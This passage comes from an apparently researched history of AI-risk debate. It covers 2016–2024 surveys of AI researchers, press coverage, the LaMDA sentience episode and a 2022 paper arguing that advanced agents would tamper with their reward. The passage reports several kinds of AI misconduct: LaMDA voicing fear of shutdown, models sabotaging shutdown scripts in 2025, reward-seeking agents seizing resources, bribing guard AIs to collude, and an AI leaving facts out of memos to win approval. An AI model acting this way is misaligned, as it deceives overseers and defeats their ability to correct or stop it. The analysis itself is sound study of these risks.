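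The higher figure spread more widely. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote in the New York Times that over 700 leading researchers had taken part in a survey, and that half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similar. They compared this to boarding an aeroplane after half its engineers had warned of a 10 per cent chance of a crash. Over 700 people did take the survey, but the "half" fits the 162 who answered the narrow question. The comparison is also imperfect, because aeroplane engineers can estimate the risk from records of past flights.

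### Dates and priorities

The headline forecast was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2059. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers about dates, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Grace (2022) pointed out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the expected wait had shortened by eight years since 2016. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. Grace and colleagues later recalculated the 2022 forecast as 2060.

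Grace also admitted that the forecast left out the answers to a very similar question. AI Impacts had asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The even-chance date for occupations was 2164, more than a century later than the date for tasks, although the two should be close because occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. Respondents asked about occupations first had to consider particular ones, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

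If a change of wording can move a forecast by a hundred years, the 5 per cent estimate for catastrophe cannot be precise either. It is reasonable evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously, but it doesn't reliably show how large the danger is.

The answers about safety research were less dramatic and probably more reliable, because they did not require a forecast. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents wanted society to give this research more or much more priority, compared with 49 per cent in 2016. The survey defined it broadly, as any research mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI, with examples ranging from making algorithms easier to interpret to policies for spreading AI's benefits. Under that definition, even someone who thought talk of extinction absurd could have answered "much more".

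Another question quoted Stuart Russell's argument that a machine will often push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 4 per cent thought it was not a real problem. Most also thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But only 27 per cent thought it was more valuable to work on than other problems at the time, while 40 per cent thought it was less valuable.

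### The same questions in other years

AI Impacts had asked nearly all of these questions in 2016, and it asked them again in October 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019.

| | 2016 | 2019 (Zhang) | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 524 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
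| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | – | 48% | 38% |
| Even chance of HLMI | 2061 | – | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance of automating all occupations | 2138 | – | 2164 | 2116 |

Zhang and colleagues rewrote many of the questions for their 2019 survey, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts does not consider most of their data directly comparable. The different wording is a simpler explanation for that year's lower figure of 2 per cent than a temporary fall in researchers' concern.

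The clearest change between 2016 and 2022 was that researchers became less optimistic. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome halved, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed the same.

ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys. Researchers brought their date for HLMI forward by 13 years, yet they became slightly less pessimistic about its effects, and the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from its 2022 high to its 2016 level. Campaigners still cite the 2022 figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the 48 per cent from 2022, although the figure was 38 per cent in the later survey, which was almost four times as large.

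The rerun also made headlines in January 2024. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented a median answer as a shared conclusion and left out the part of the question about people surviving without power. Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* also reported that nearly 58 per cent of researchers agreed AI could have catastrophic consequences. That was the share who, when asked for probabilities rather than agreement, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

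The 2023 answers also give little support for any particular policy. When Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose slower, 39 per cent faster and 27 per cent the current speed.

### The NLP survey and its nuclear war

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, based mainly at New York University and the University of Washington, surveyed a different community, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked respondents whether they agreed with about 32 controversial statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022).

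Michael and colleagues advertised the survey on a mailing list, on Twitter, in person and with free stickers at a conference in Dublin, and promised to give ten dollars to charity for each reply. Although 480 people finished it, the reported results cover only the 327 who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 6,323 people met that condition, so roughly 5 per cent of them completed the survey. Americans made up 58 per cent of the respondents but 35 per cent of the members of the field's professional association, while Chinese researchers made up 3 per cent of the respondents and 9 per cent of the members. Thirty-seven per cent of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, which Michael and colleagues considered a likely source of bias.

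One statement that became famous described a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" as a "plausible" result of "decisions made by AI" or machine-learning systems. Thirty-six per cent of respondents agreed at least weakly, excluding those who called the question ill-posed or felt too poorly informed to answer.

"Plausible" in the statement could mean a probability of 30 per cent to one person and 1 per cent to another, or just that the idea is not absurd. "Decisions made by AI" seems to exclude a person who uses AI to design a weapon. And a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity or its prospects, so the 36 per cent does not measure belief in existential risk.

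Some respondents also complained that the wording "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed to something milder, so Michael and colleagues thought the figure understated serious concern about harm from AI. Others objected that AI systems do not make decisions, because people choose the training data, design and use behind every such "decision". The comments showed that respondents had imagined very different events, including a system misreading unfamiliar data and launching weapons.

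Women (46 per cent) and members of underrepresented minorities (53 per cent) agreed more often than respondents overall. Michael and colleagues suggest that experience of present harms from AI had made these groups more pessimistic about managing future technology. If so, this complicates the view that AI ethics and AI safety are rival camps, since the people with most reason to worry about discrimination were also more likely to believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

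Eighty-seven per cent of respondents expected NLP research to do more good than harm in future, and about a third of them also thought a catastrophe plausible. Opinion on artificial general intelligence (AGI) was divided. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that understanding its potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57 per cent saw recent large models as significant steps towards it.

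Respondents were poor judges of each other's views. Only 17 per cent believed that existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but respondents had guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues believed it. The minority's view has held up better than most respondents would have predicted, since larger models trained in broadly the same way went on to do much of what the field had been working towards.

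### How newspapers reported it, twice

The first news stories appeared within months. New Scientist reported that a third of scientists working on AI said it could cause a global disaster, and The Times reported that a third of scientists feared "judgment day from robots". IFLScience kept the comparison with nuclear war and explained who had taken part, but it opened by saying that a third "believe it could cause" such a catastrophe, and left out the word "plausible".

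In April 2023, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI included the results in its annual report on the state of AI, and the press covered them again. In the Fortune article *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, Bove (2023) attributed the number to "a new Stanford report" and described the respondents as researchers "surveyed by Stanford". Futurism also credited the survey to Stanford but, unlike most coverage, noted that the statement was about decisions by AI and not about people misusing it.

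Nobody at Stanford had run the survey, and the answers were almost a year old. The researchers had answered about six months before ChatGPT was released, but a reader in April 2023, a few weeks after Musk and others had called for a pause in AI development, would naturally have assumed that ChatGPT had alarmed them. The true date makes the result more interesting, because it shows how widespread the concern already was when few people outside the field were paying attention.

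### Ninety-seven conversations

People answer surveys in about fifteen minutes, often on subjects they have hardly considered. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, instead interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022 to hear how they would respond to the arguments for existential risk from AI. Most of them had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates later analysed the conversations with Maheen Shermohammed.

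Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was instrumental convergence, in particular the incentive to avoid shutdown. Gates illustrated it with an AI chief executive that must describe each decision in a short memo so that people can approve or reject it. If the system aims at approval, it has a reason to leave out anything that might lead them to reject the decision.

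The researchers were fairly evenly split on both. Their commonest objections to the first argument were:

- Ordinary progress in AI would solve the problem along the way.
- People have alignment problems with each other too, and society copes.
- Developers would test systems and catch the faults before release.
- Designers would not choose such a bad objective.
- A system does not need perfect alignment to be safe.

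The researchers mostly responded to the second argument by saying that nobody would design an objective that produced such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. LeCun had given Russell nearly the same answers on Facebook in 2019, and Pinker had repeated some of them in 2020. The interviews suggest that a large part of the field shared these objections.

The objections also depend heavily on competent people noticing problems in time. The researchers doubted that anyone would build a machine with the wrong objective and leave it running, though few denied that such a machine could do harm. Seventeen researchers said they were more worried about misuse.

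About three quarters expected something like AGI to arrive eventually, though many thought it was more than 50 years away. Seventy-six per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Some of the disagreement in the surveys may therefore have come from people who first encountered the argument on the questionnaire.

When Gates contacted participants again five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These are large numbers for a single conversation, but participants were reporting to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group of researchers interviewed about something else. If the true figures were even half as high, opinion in the field was not very firmly settled in 2022, which is another reason not to rely too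 heavily on anyone's estimate of 5 per cent.

### Who did not answer

The most obvious weakness of the AI Impacts survey is that 83 per cent of the people invited did not take part. If people who were worried about AI were more likely to reply, the results would overstate concern, and the survey alone cannot rule this out. About 268 people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. They were 48 per cent of those who answered the question, but only 6 per cent of those invited.

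Grace has collected evidence that the bias in who responded is small. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published on 31 October 2025, she answered critics, mostly with data from the 2023 rerun. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no strong reason to seek out a survey about AI risk, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was still 5 per cent. People who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9 per cent, according to Grace and colleagues. Committed campaigners could therefore have raised the average, but they do not explain the 5 per cent given by people who had barely considered the subject.

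Some safety researchers took part. AI Impacts thanked Alex Turner, who had proved the theorem about power-seeking, by name as a 2022 participant. He was eligible because safety researchers publish at the same conferences as other researchers. In 2023 only about a tenth of respondents called the social effects of such machines a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many safety researchers there can have been.

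Grace also sent the 2022 invitations under different names and logos, including Oxford's and MIRI's. The response rate hardly changed. She does not describe this as a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

The defence is weaker on people who dropped out partway. Grace points out that 95 per cent of respondents finished the 2023 survey, so drop-outs could barely have affected it. In 2022 only 73 per cent finished. Of that year's 738 respondents, 559 answered the main question about good and bad outcomes. If the other 179 would all have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 per cent, the share putting it at 10 per cent or more would have been 36 per cent instead of 48. This worst case is unlikely, because many of the 179 must have left before they saw any mention of extinction. But 36 per cent happens to be very close to the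 38 per cent that AI Impacts found a year later with hardly any drop-outs.

### Dietterich's criticism and AI Impacts' reply

Tom Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI who had signed the open letter of 2015, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His main example was the instruction to assume that HLMI would exist, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion.

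He was right about the main question, which told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 5 per cent chance of disaster if it does, puts the overall chance of disaster at 2.5 per cent. Headlines left out that condition. But the two questions about extinction did not include the instruction, and their median answers were 5 and 10 per cent, so the assumption cannot explain the result.

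Dietterich is also an example of someone who opened the AI Impacts survey and left because of its subject, which could bias the results. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome no chance, about 48 per cent of everyone who opened the survey would still have given it at least 5 per cent. The median would have fallen only slightly, to just below 5 per cent.

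Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it. He objected that the questions about extinction specified no mechanism. The complaint is fair, and it doesn't apply to Carlsmith's six premises. But specifying a mechanism would have created another problem, because naming a cause may raise people's estimates, as the narrow question about losing control had shown.

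Margaret Mitchell, the former joint leader of Google's ethical AI team, ignored her invitation because she does not usually answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that busy senior people would be missing, and she criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. She was right that senior people replied less, as researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average. Their opinions were similar to everyone else's, though, with 59 per cent giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. Including the ethics conferences might have changed the results more, but nobody can say in which direction, given how the minorities in the NLP survey answered.

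Critics also pointed to the surveys' funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the surveys that Grace and colleagues describe. The FTX Future Fund had encouraged the 2022 survey and would have helped to pay for it if FTX had not gone bankrupt. AI Impacts replied that such funding is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular donor, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct, presumably her October 2022 counterarguments.

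That is a good answer to the charge that the results were rigged, for which nobody has produced evidence. It does not address the milder complaint that donors who care about extinction pay for surveys that ask about extinction, and a newspaper then reports the answer as what researchers think about AI. A funder with other interests would have paid for other questions, and the same researchers' answers would have led to different headlines.

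People who write "5 per cent" also may not mean it. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament questioned members of the public too, and found that some gave extinction risks almost a million times lower if they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace answered that a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and that many wrote 10 or more. Researchers are also more used to numbers than the public. Still, nobody seems to have tried showing them such examples first, which would be a cheap and useful experiment.

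Dietterich's broadest point was that most people who answer such surveys have not analysed the risk carefully. Grace and colleagues largely agree, writing that experts' predictions should not count as "a reliable guide to objective truth". They think the surveys are still worth doing because people had often claimed that nobody who worked on AI was worried. Etzioni had come close to saying this in 2018. The surveys are strong evidence against that claim, even if every probability in them is badly wrong.

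### Later surveys

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, supports Gates's impression that many researchers did not know the arguments. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field took this as a reason to explain the ideas better. But people who find the subject silly could equally be choosing not to read about it, and a sample of 111 cannot show whether the unfamiliarity or the lack of worry came first.

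A much larger survey the same year seemed to contradict all of this. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand:

| Concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Other misuse | 9.9% |
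| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam's title answers its question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because a person can think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts reports that only 4 per cent of the people invited to Karanam's survey replied, so it is at least as open to the complaint about non-response.

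The answers do show that few researchers bring up extinction when nobody mentions it first, which the probability questions could not show. Even with alignment and disempowerment added, the total is no more than about 8 per cent, less than the share who named malicious use. The 2023 AI Impacts rerun points the same way, since 86 per cent of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other listed scenario.

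AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The organization describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own survey the year before had 2,778 respondents.

In 2023 researchers expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics. Less than three years later, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture of 1946. Like the superforecasters, the researchers had expected slower progress, and they were also wrong about which abilities would come first.

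## 2022: press coverage and public opinion

Few people outside the field read surveys of researchers or the forums where Yudkowsky and Christiano argued. In the summer of 2022, they were more likely to hear about advanced AI through Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had feelings. "Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward", a theoretical paper, and *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's best-selling book about the distant future, also attracted wide coverage before ChatGPT was released that November.

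### Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, for discriminatory or hateful language. When he talked to it about religion, its replies turned to its own rights and personhood. Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022), published in the Washington Post on 11 June, reported his claim that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said that if he had not known it was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics.

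When Lemoine asked LaMDA what it was afraid of, the reply described "a very deep fear of being turned off" and compared shutdown to death.

Lemoine had been more careful inside the company. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, a document he shared with executives that April, he wrote that nobody could yet answer the question definitively but that people should take it seriously. When Lemoine (2022) published the interview, he explained that he and a collaborator had combined several conversations and edited some of their own prompts, but none of LaMDA's replies. He told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest that LaMDA was a person, and had only then tried to prove it by experiment.

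When Tiku tried LaMDA herself and asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said it had assumed she wanted a robot because she had never treated it like a person. He may well have been right that the replies depended on the questioner, but that would also explain the replies he got when he asked about fear and death. Asking LaMDA about itself can't show whether it is sentient if yes and no both count as signs that it is.

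Two Google executives, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, looked into Lemoine's claims and dismissed them. The company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, after he had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoken to a representative of a congressional committee. A spokesman said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "and lots of evidence against it". Google fired Lemoine in July.

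Researchers mostly sided with Google. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Emily Bender told Tiku that machines could now generate words mindlessly, but people had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. Margaret Mitchell, who used to introduce Lemoine to new colleagues as Google's conscience, read a shortened version of his document and saw a computer program. However, Agüera y Arcas had written in The Economist that same week that neural networks were striding towards consciousness.

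The story led many readers to associate advanced AI with consciousness. *Google Engineer Makes Alarming Claim About Chatbot* (Johnson, 2022) opened by asking whether "our computer overlords" had arrived, and suggested that a sentient LaMDA might be the first step in a nightmare that critics of AI had long warned about. Google's spokesman also linked the two ideas when he referred to the long-term possibility of "sentient or general AI".

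The alignment argument does not depend on machines being conscious, since Russell's coffee robot would disable its off switch whether or not it felt anything. LaMDA's reply about being turned off sounds like instrumental convergence, but an imitation of human conversation would contain such sentences anyway, and Lemoine did not report that LaMDA did anything to stay on. Whether a machine is conscious does not determine whether it will accept shutdown or sabotage the shutdown script, as several models did in experiments in 2025. Researchers who rejected Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient were not rejecting the case for existential risk, although a casual reader could easily have thought they were.

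The illusion that worried Mitchell persisted. Metz (2022), in *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?*, described how even Ben Goertzel was briefly taken aback when a robot he had built to mimic the language of his books said something like his own words at the right moment. A caption later added to Prater's *Google's AI chatbot* (2022) notes that many other people have since become convinced that chatbots are conscious, and that Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, has warned about this.

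### The argument about reward

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* appeared in AI Magazine in August 2022. Its authors were Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford; Michael Osborne, also at Oxford; and Marcus Hutter, who worked at DeepMind and held an honorary professorship at the Australian National University. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns which actions bring reward and then chooses actions to get as much reward as possible.

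Cohen and Hutter explained the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Assuming that the box is accurate removes the usual problem of specifying what people want.

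The agent's past experience fits two explanations equally well. Its reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by putting paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees. After that, it has no reason to care about the box or the world that the box measures.

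A calculation with invented numbers shows why the agent might run the test. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent thinks each explanation is 50 per cent likely, and it would lose at most one reward of 0.6 by testing. If the camera explanation is right, a card with a 1 on it will raise every later reward by 0.4. Over 10,000 later rewards, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 2,000, far more than the possible loss. An agent that cares about only two later rewards would expect to gain 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 it could lose, so it would not run the test.

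An agent with a card in front of its camera still has to keep it there, and people or an asteroid might remove it. The agent can always use more energy to make the camera slightly safer, and its objective gives it no reason to stop. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen said that the agent would act to cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and Cohen and his co-authors concluded that people would lose the competition for it and die.

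The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen went through in the interview:

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do | A system for a narrow task may do well without such reasoning |
| 2. It plans rationally when uncertain, and sees the value of finding out | Cohen has designed an agent that does not, though he had to do so deliberately |
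| 3. It does not start out thinking the camera explanation far less likely than the box | A chess program would find "I am rewarded for winning" much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| 4. Experiments are cheap | They are expensive for an agent that plans only a few steps ahead |
| 5. Some available course of action would let it take control of its reward | It may have too few ways to affect the world |
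| 6. A much more advanced agent beats a weaker one in any contest it can win | Cohen thought this one clearly true |

The first four assumptions imply only that the agent would tamper with its reward. The last two are needed to conclude that the tampering would be catastrophic, so people who doubt that a machine could take over the world can accept the first four without alarm. Cohen thought that tampering openly without taking over would be a poor strategy, because people would notice and shut the agent down. An absence of tampering in weaker systems would therefore offer little reassurance.

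His interviewers suggested, as LeCun had in 2019, that other AI systems might act as guards. Cohen replied that the guards would have the same weakness, because a more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them for ever and they would have no reason to refuse.

They also raised Alex Turner's objection that reward shapes a system during training without becoming the thing it pursues. A breeder might select dogs for good behaviour without any of the dogs learning about the selection. Cohen answered that an agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what counts as success in each, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with what it observes. He also found it hard to believe that a system could obtain far more reward than any person without trying to. His answer is good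 for agents that must discover their task as they go, but weaker for systems that can rely on habits learned in training.

The authors asked other researchers to design agents that break one of the assumptions, and suggested that governments might ban agents that plan over long periods with a lot of computing power in places with people. They thought few enough developers were attempting such agents that persuasion might work. That was more plausible in 2022 than it is now, because the leading companies all build agents for long tasks. Most of these agents are still language models, though, rather than the pure reward-seekers the paper describes.

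### "AI will eliminate humanity"

Cohen summarised the paper on Twitter on 6 September, writing that "under the conditions we have identified", an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely". About a week later Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported it under the headline "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity", which left out the conditions and presented the outcome as certain rather than likely.

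Slashdot relayed the story as *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*, and IFLScience's *Google DeepMind scientist's paper finds AI existential catastrophe not just possible* repeated Cohen's phrase without his conditions. The headline of Das (2022), *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future*, was cautious, but the article began with "a high probability" that AI would wipe out humanity. BGR's *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy Mankind* was the least accurate. The paper's argument includes no date, and Cohen said in his interview that such agents might plausibly be another 80 years away, though he did not think that particularly likely.

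By contrast, the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* described the subject as "AI that does not yet exist", said the conclusion depended on several assumptions, and ended with Cohen saying there was still plenty of time to act. The phrase that made the best headline came from Cohen, but he had stated the condition first in the same sentence.

The Motherboard article was also much less alarming than its headline. It reported the authors' admission that nearly all their assumptions were "contestable or conceivably avoidable", and gave a lot of space to Khadijah Abdurahman, a critic of the algorithms that American child welfare agencies use. She said that worrying about extinction by a superintelligent AI "seems like a fear of God". The article explained the technology poorly. It described generative adversarial networks, which produce images by setting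 two programs against each other, as the most successful AI of the day, although the paper was about reinforcement learning.

DeepMind asked Motherboard to remove its name. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, the company said that Hutter had done the work only in his university position and that the journal had listed DeepMind as his affiliation in "error". Cohen also asked for a correction. Vice refused to change the headline because it contained no factual error. Hutter's website described him as a senior researcher at DeepMind, so the headline was literally true, but it suggested that the company endorsed the paper.

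DeepMind declined to comment on whether it agreed with the conclusion. Its distance from the paper is weak evidence that its staff disagreed, since several members of its alignment team had accepted that summer that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over. Timnit Gebru saw a double standard, tweeting that when she had asked Google whether she could publish her paper on language models under a different affiliation, she "was met with laughter".

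### MacAskill's book and Roose's column

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, brought longtermism to its largest audience up to then. Piper, in a piece also titled *What We Owe The Future*, lists a place on the New York Times best-seller list, a New Yorker profile, and reviews in the Wall Street Journal, The Guardian and many other publications. MacAskill's *Media* page adds a Time cover and at least six podcasts in that month.

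Readers who knew the book only through this coverage could have misjudged MacAskill's view of AI. The subtitle of the New Yorker profile, Lewis-Kraus's *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (2022), described his followers as people who "fret about runaway A.I." and raised the question of whether they had lost their way. But in a footnote to the book, MacAskill put the chance of people losing control of the future to AI this century at about 3 per cent. That is lower than Ord's 10 per cent for existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, and Piper wrote that most longtermists were substantially more pessimistic than MacAskill.

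MacAskill was more worried that people would succeed in giving AI systems the goals they chose, but would choose bad ones. A powerful AI built on the values of the twenty-first century might keep them in force for ever, much as one built in 1700 might have preserved slavery. If he was right, improving people's values before such an AI was built would be one of the most useful things anyone could do. Piper thought it more likely that developers would not know how to set an AI's goals at all, in which case better human values would make no difference to how it behaved. She agreed with nearly all of MacAskill's worldview, but noticed that his book lacked the fear most longtermists felt.

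Time's cover story, Bajekal's *Want to Do More Good?* (2022), treated AI as a minor subject. It was mainly about giving money away and the strain of trying to live well in an unequal world. Bajekal named advanced AI among the risks MacAskill had studied, alongside climate change, man-made pathogens and nuclear weapons, but did not explain how it might become dangerous. She also reported that Open Philanthropy had granted over 440 million dollars in 2021, with 28 per cent going to longtermist work and a third to global health and development. Two months later, the headline of MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described a movement in which the far future counted "a lot more than the present", a description that the 2021 grants don't fit very well. By the end of the year, the collapse of FTX had replaced the book as the main story about effective altruism.

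In *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, a New York Times column published on 24 August, Roose (2022) argued that progress in images, text, programming and biology had become obvious even to ordinary people, and that many experts now expected major changes soon. He had spent days using DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that turns written descriptions into pictures.

Roose took his main figure from Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she had put the chance of "transformational" AI by 2036 at 15 per cent, and she had just raised it to 35 per cent. Roose explained the term as AI good enough to cause large economic and social changes, such as eliminating most white-collar jobs. Cotra's forecast was about capability and did not estimate the chance of catastrophe, although she told him that such changes "could be really scary".

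Roose admitted that journalists, himself included, relied on outdated science-fiction examples such as Skynet and HAL 9000, and illustrated articles about software with photographs of factory robots. He wanted politicians to learn how the systems worked, and recommended Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, but did not want them to stoke fears of an AI apocalypse. The main dangers he described were fake images, targeted misinformation and bots that people might mistake for humans. He too repeated the confusion about sentience that the LaMDA story had encouraged, writing that sceptics might be right that AI would not reach "human-level sentience" for many years.

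The column drew a reply the same day. In *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype*, Karpf complained that technology journalists had seemed convinced since DALL-E 2 that the future was about to arrive. But he admitted that AI companies, unlike the promoters of the metaverse, had real achievements to show. ChatGPT appeared three months later, and Roose's judgement of the pace of AI progress has held up much better than Karpf's call to curb the hype.

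### What the public thought

The most detailed survey of the American public from these years is by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who questioned 2,000 people in 2018 and published a report in 2019. They asked what effect high-level machine intelligence would have on humanity. According to AI Impacts, the answers were:

| Expected outcome | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
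| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 34 per cent to 26. Yet more people supported developing such machines (31 per cent) than opposed it (27 per cent), so at least some of those who expected harm did not oppose building them.

The 12 per cent and the 5 per cent from the surveys of machine-learning researchers measure different things. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents each picked one outcome, while the researchers divided 100 per cent among five. A member of the public who thought extinction had a 10 per cent chance and a good outcome 60 per cent would naturally have picked "on balance good", and so would not be counted in the 12 per cent.

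The public also expected powerful AI sooner than researchers did. The median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave an even chance of human-level AI by around 2060. Their definition was stricter, requiring machines to beat human workers at every task, but the Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* argues that this does not explain the gap, partly because a 2017 pilot survey of Americans using a definition from the researchers' survey gave similar results. The public's forecast looks less naive in late 2026 than it did in 2019, though robots still struggle with much physical work.

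Extinction was one of many public concerns about AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, respondents considered 13 problems that governments and companies would have to manage, and Dafoe said the public thought the whole range important, from privacy and fairness to extreme risks. Forty-nine per cent disagreed that AI and automation would create more jobs than they eliminated, and 27 per cent agreed. Another question concerned "harmful consequences" of AI as a global risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* defines these as intended or unintended consequences that cause widespread harm to people, the economy or the environment, so the answers do not distinguish concern about misuse from concern about loss of control. Respondents trusted university researchers and the US military most to develop AI, and Facebook least.

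Monmouth University had asked a more direct question in 2015, the year of the first open letter, and found that 44 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. When Monmouth repeated the question in January 2023, the figure was 55 per cent.

In 2019 and 2021, Gallup's World Risk Poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation asked people in more than a hundred countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Both times, roughly four in ten said it would mostly help and three in ten said it would mostly harm. Opinion varied widely between countries, and North Americans were far more pessimistic than people in East Asia. The question did not specify any kind of harm, so people worried about unemployment and people worried about extinction would have given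 the same answer.

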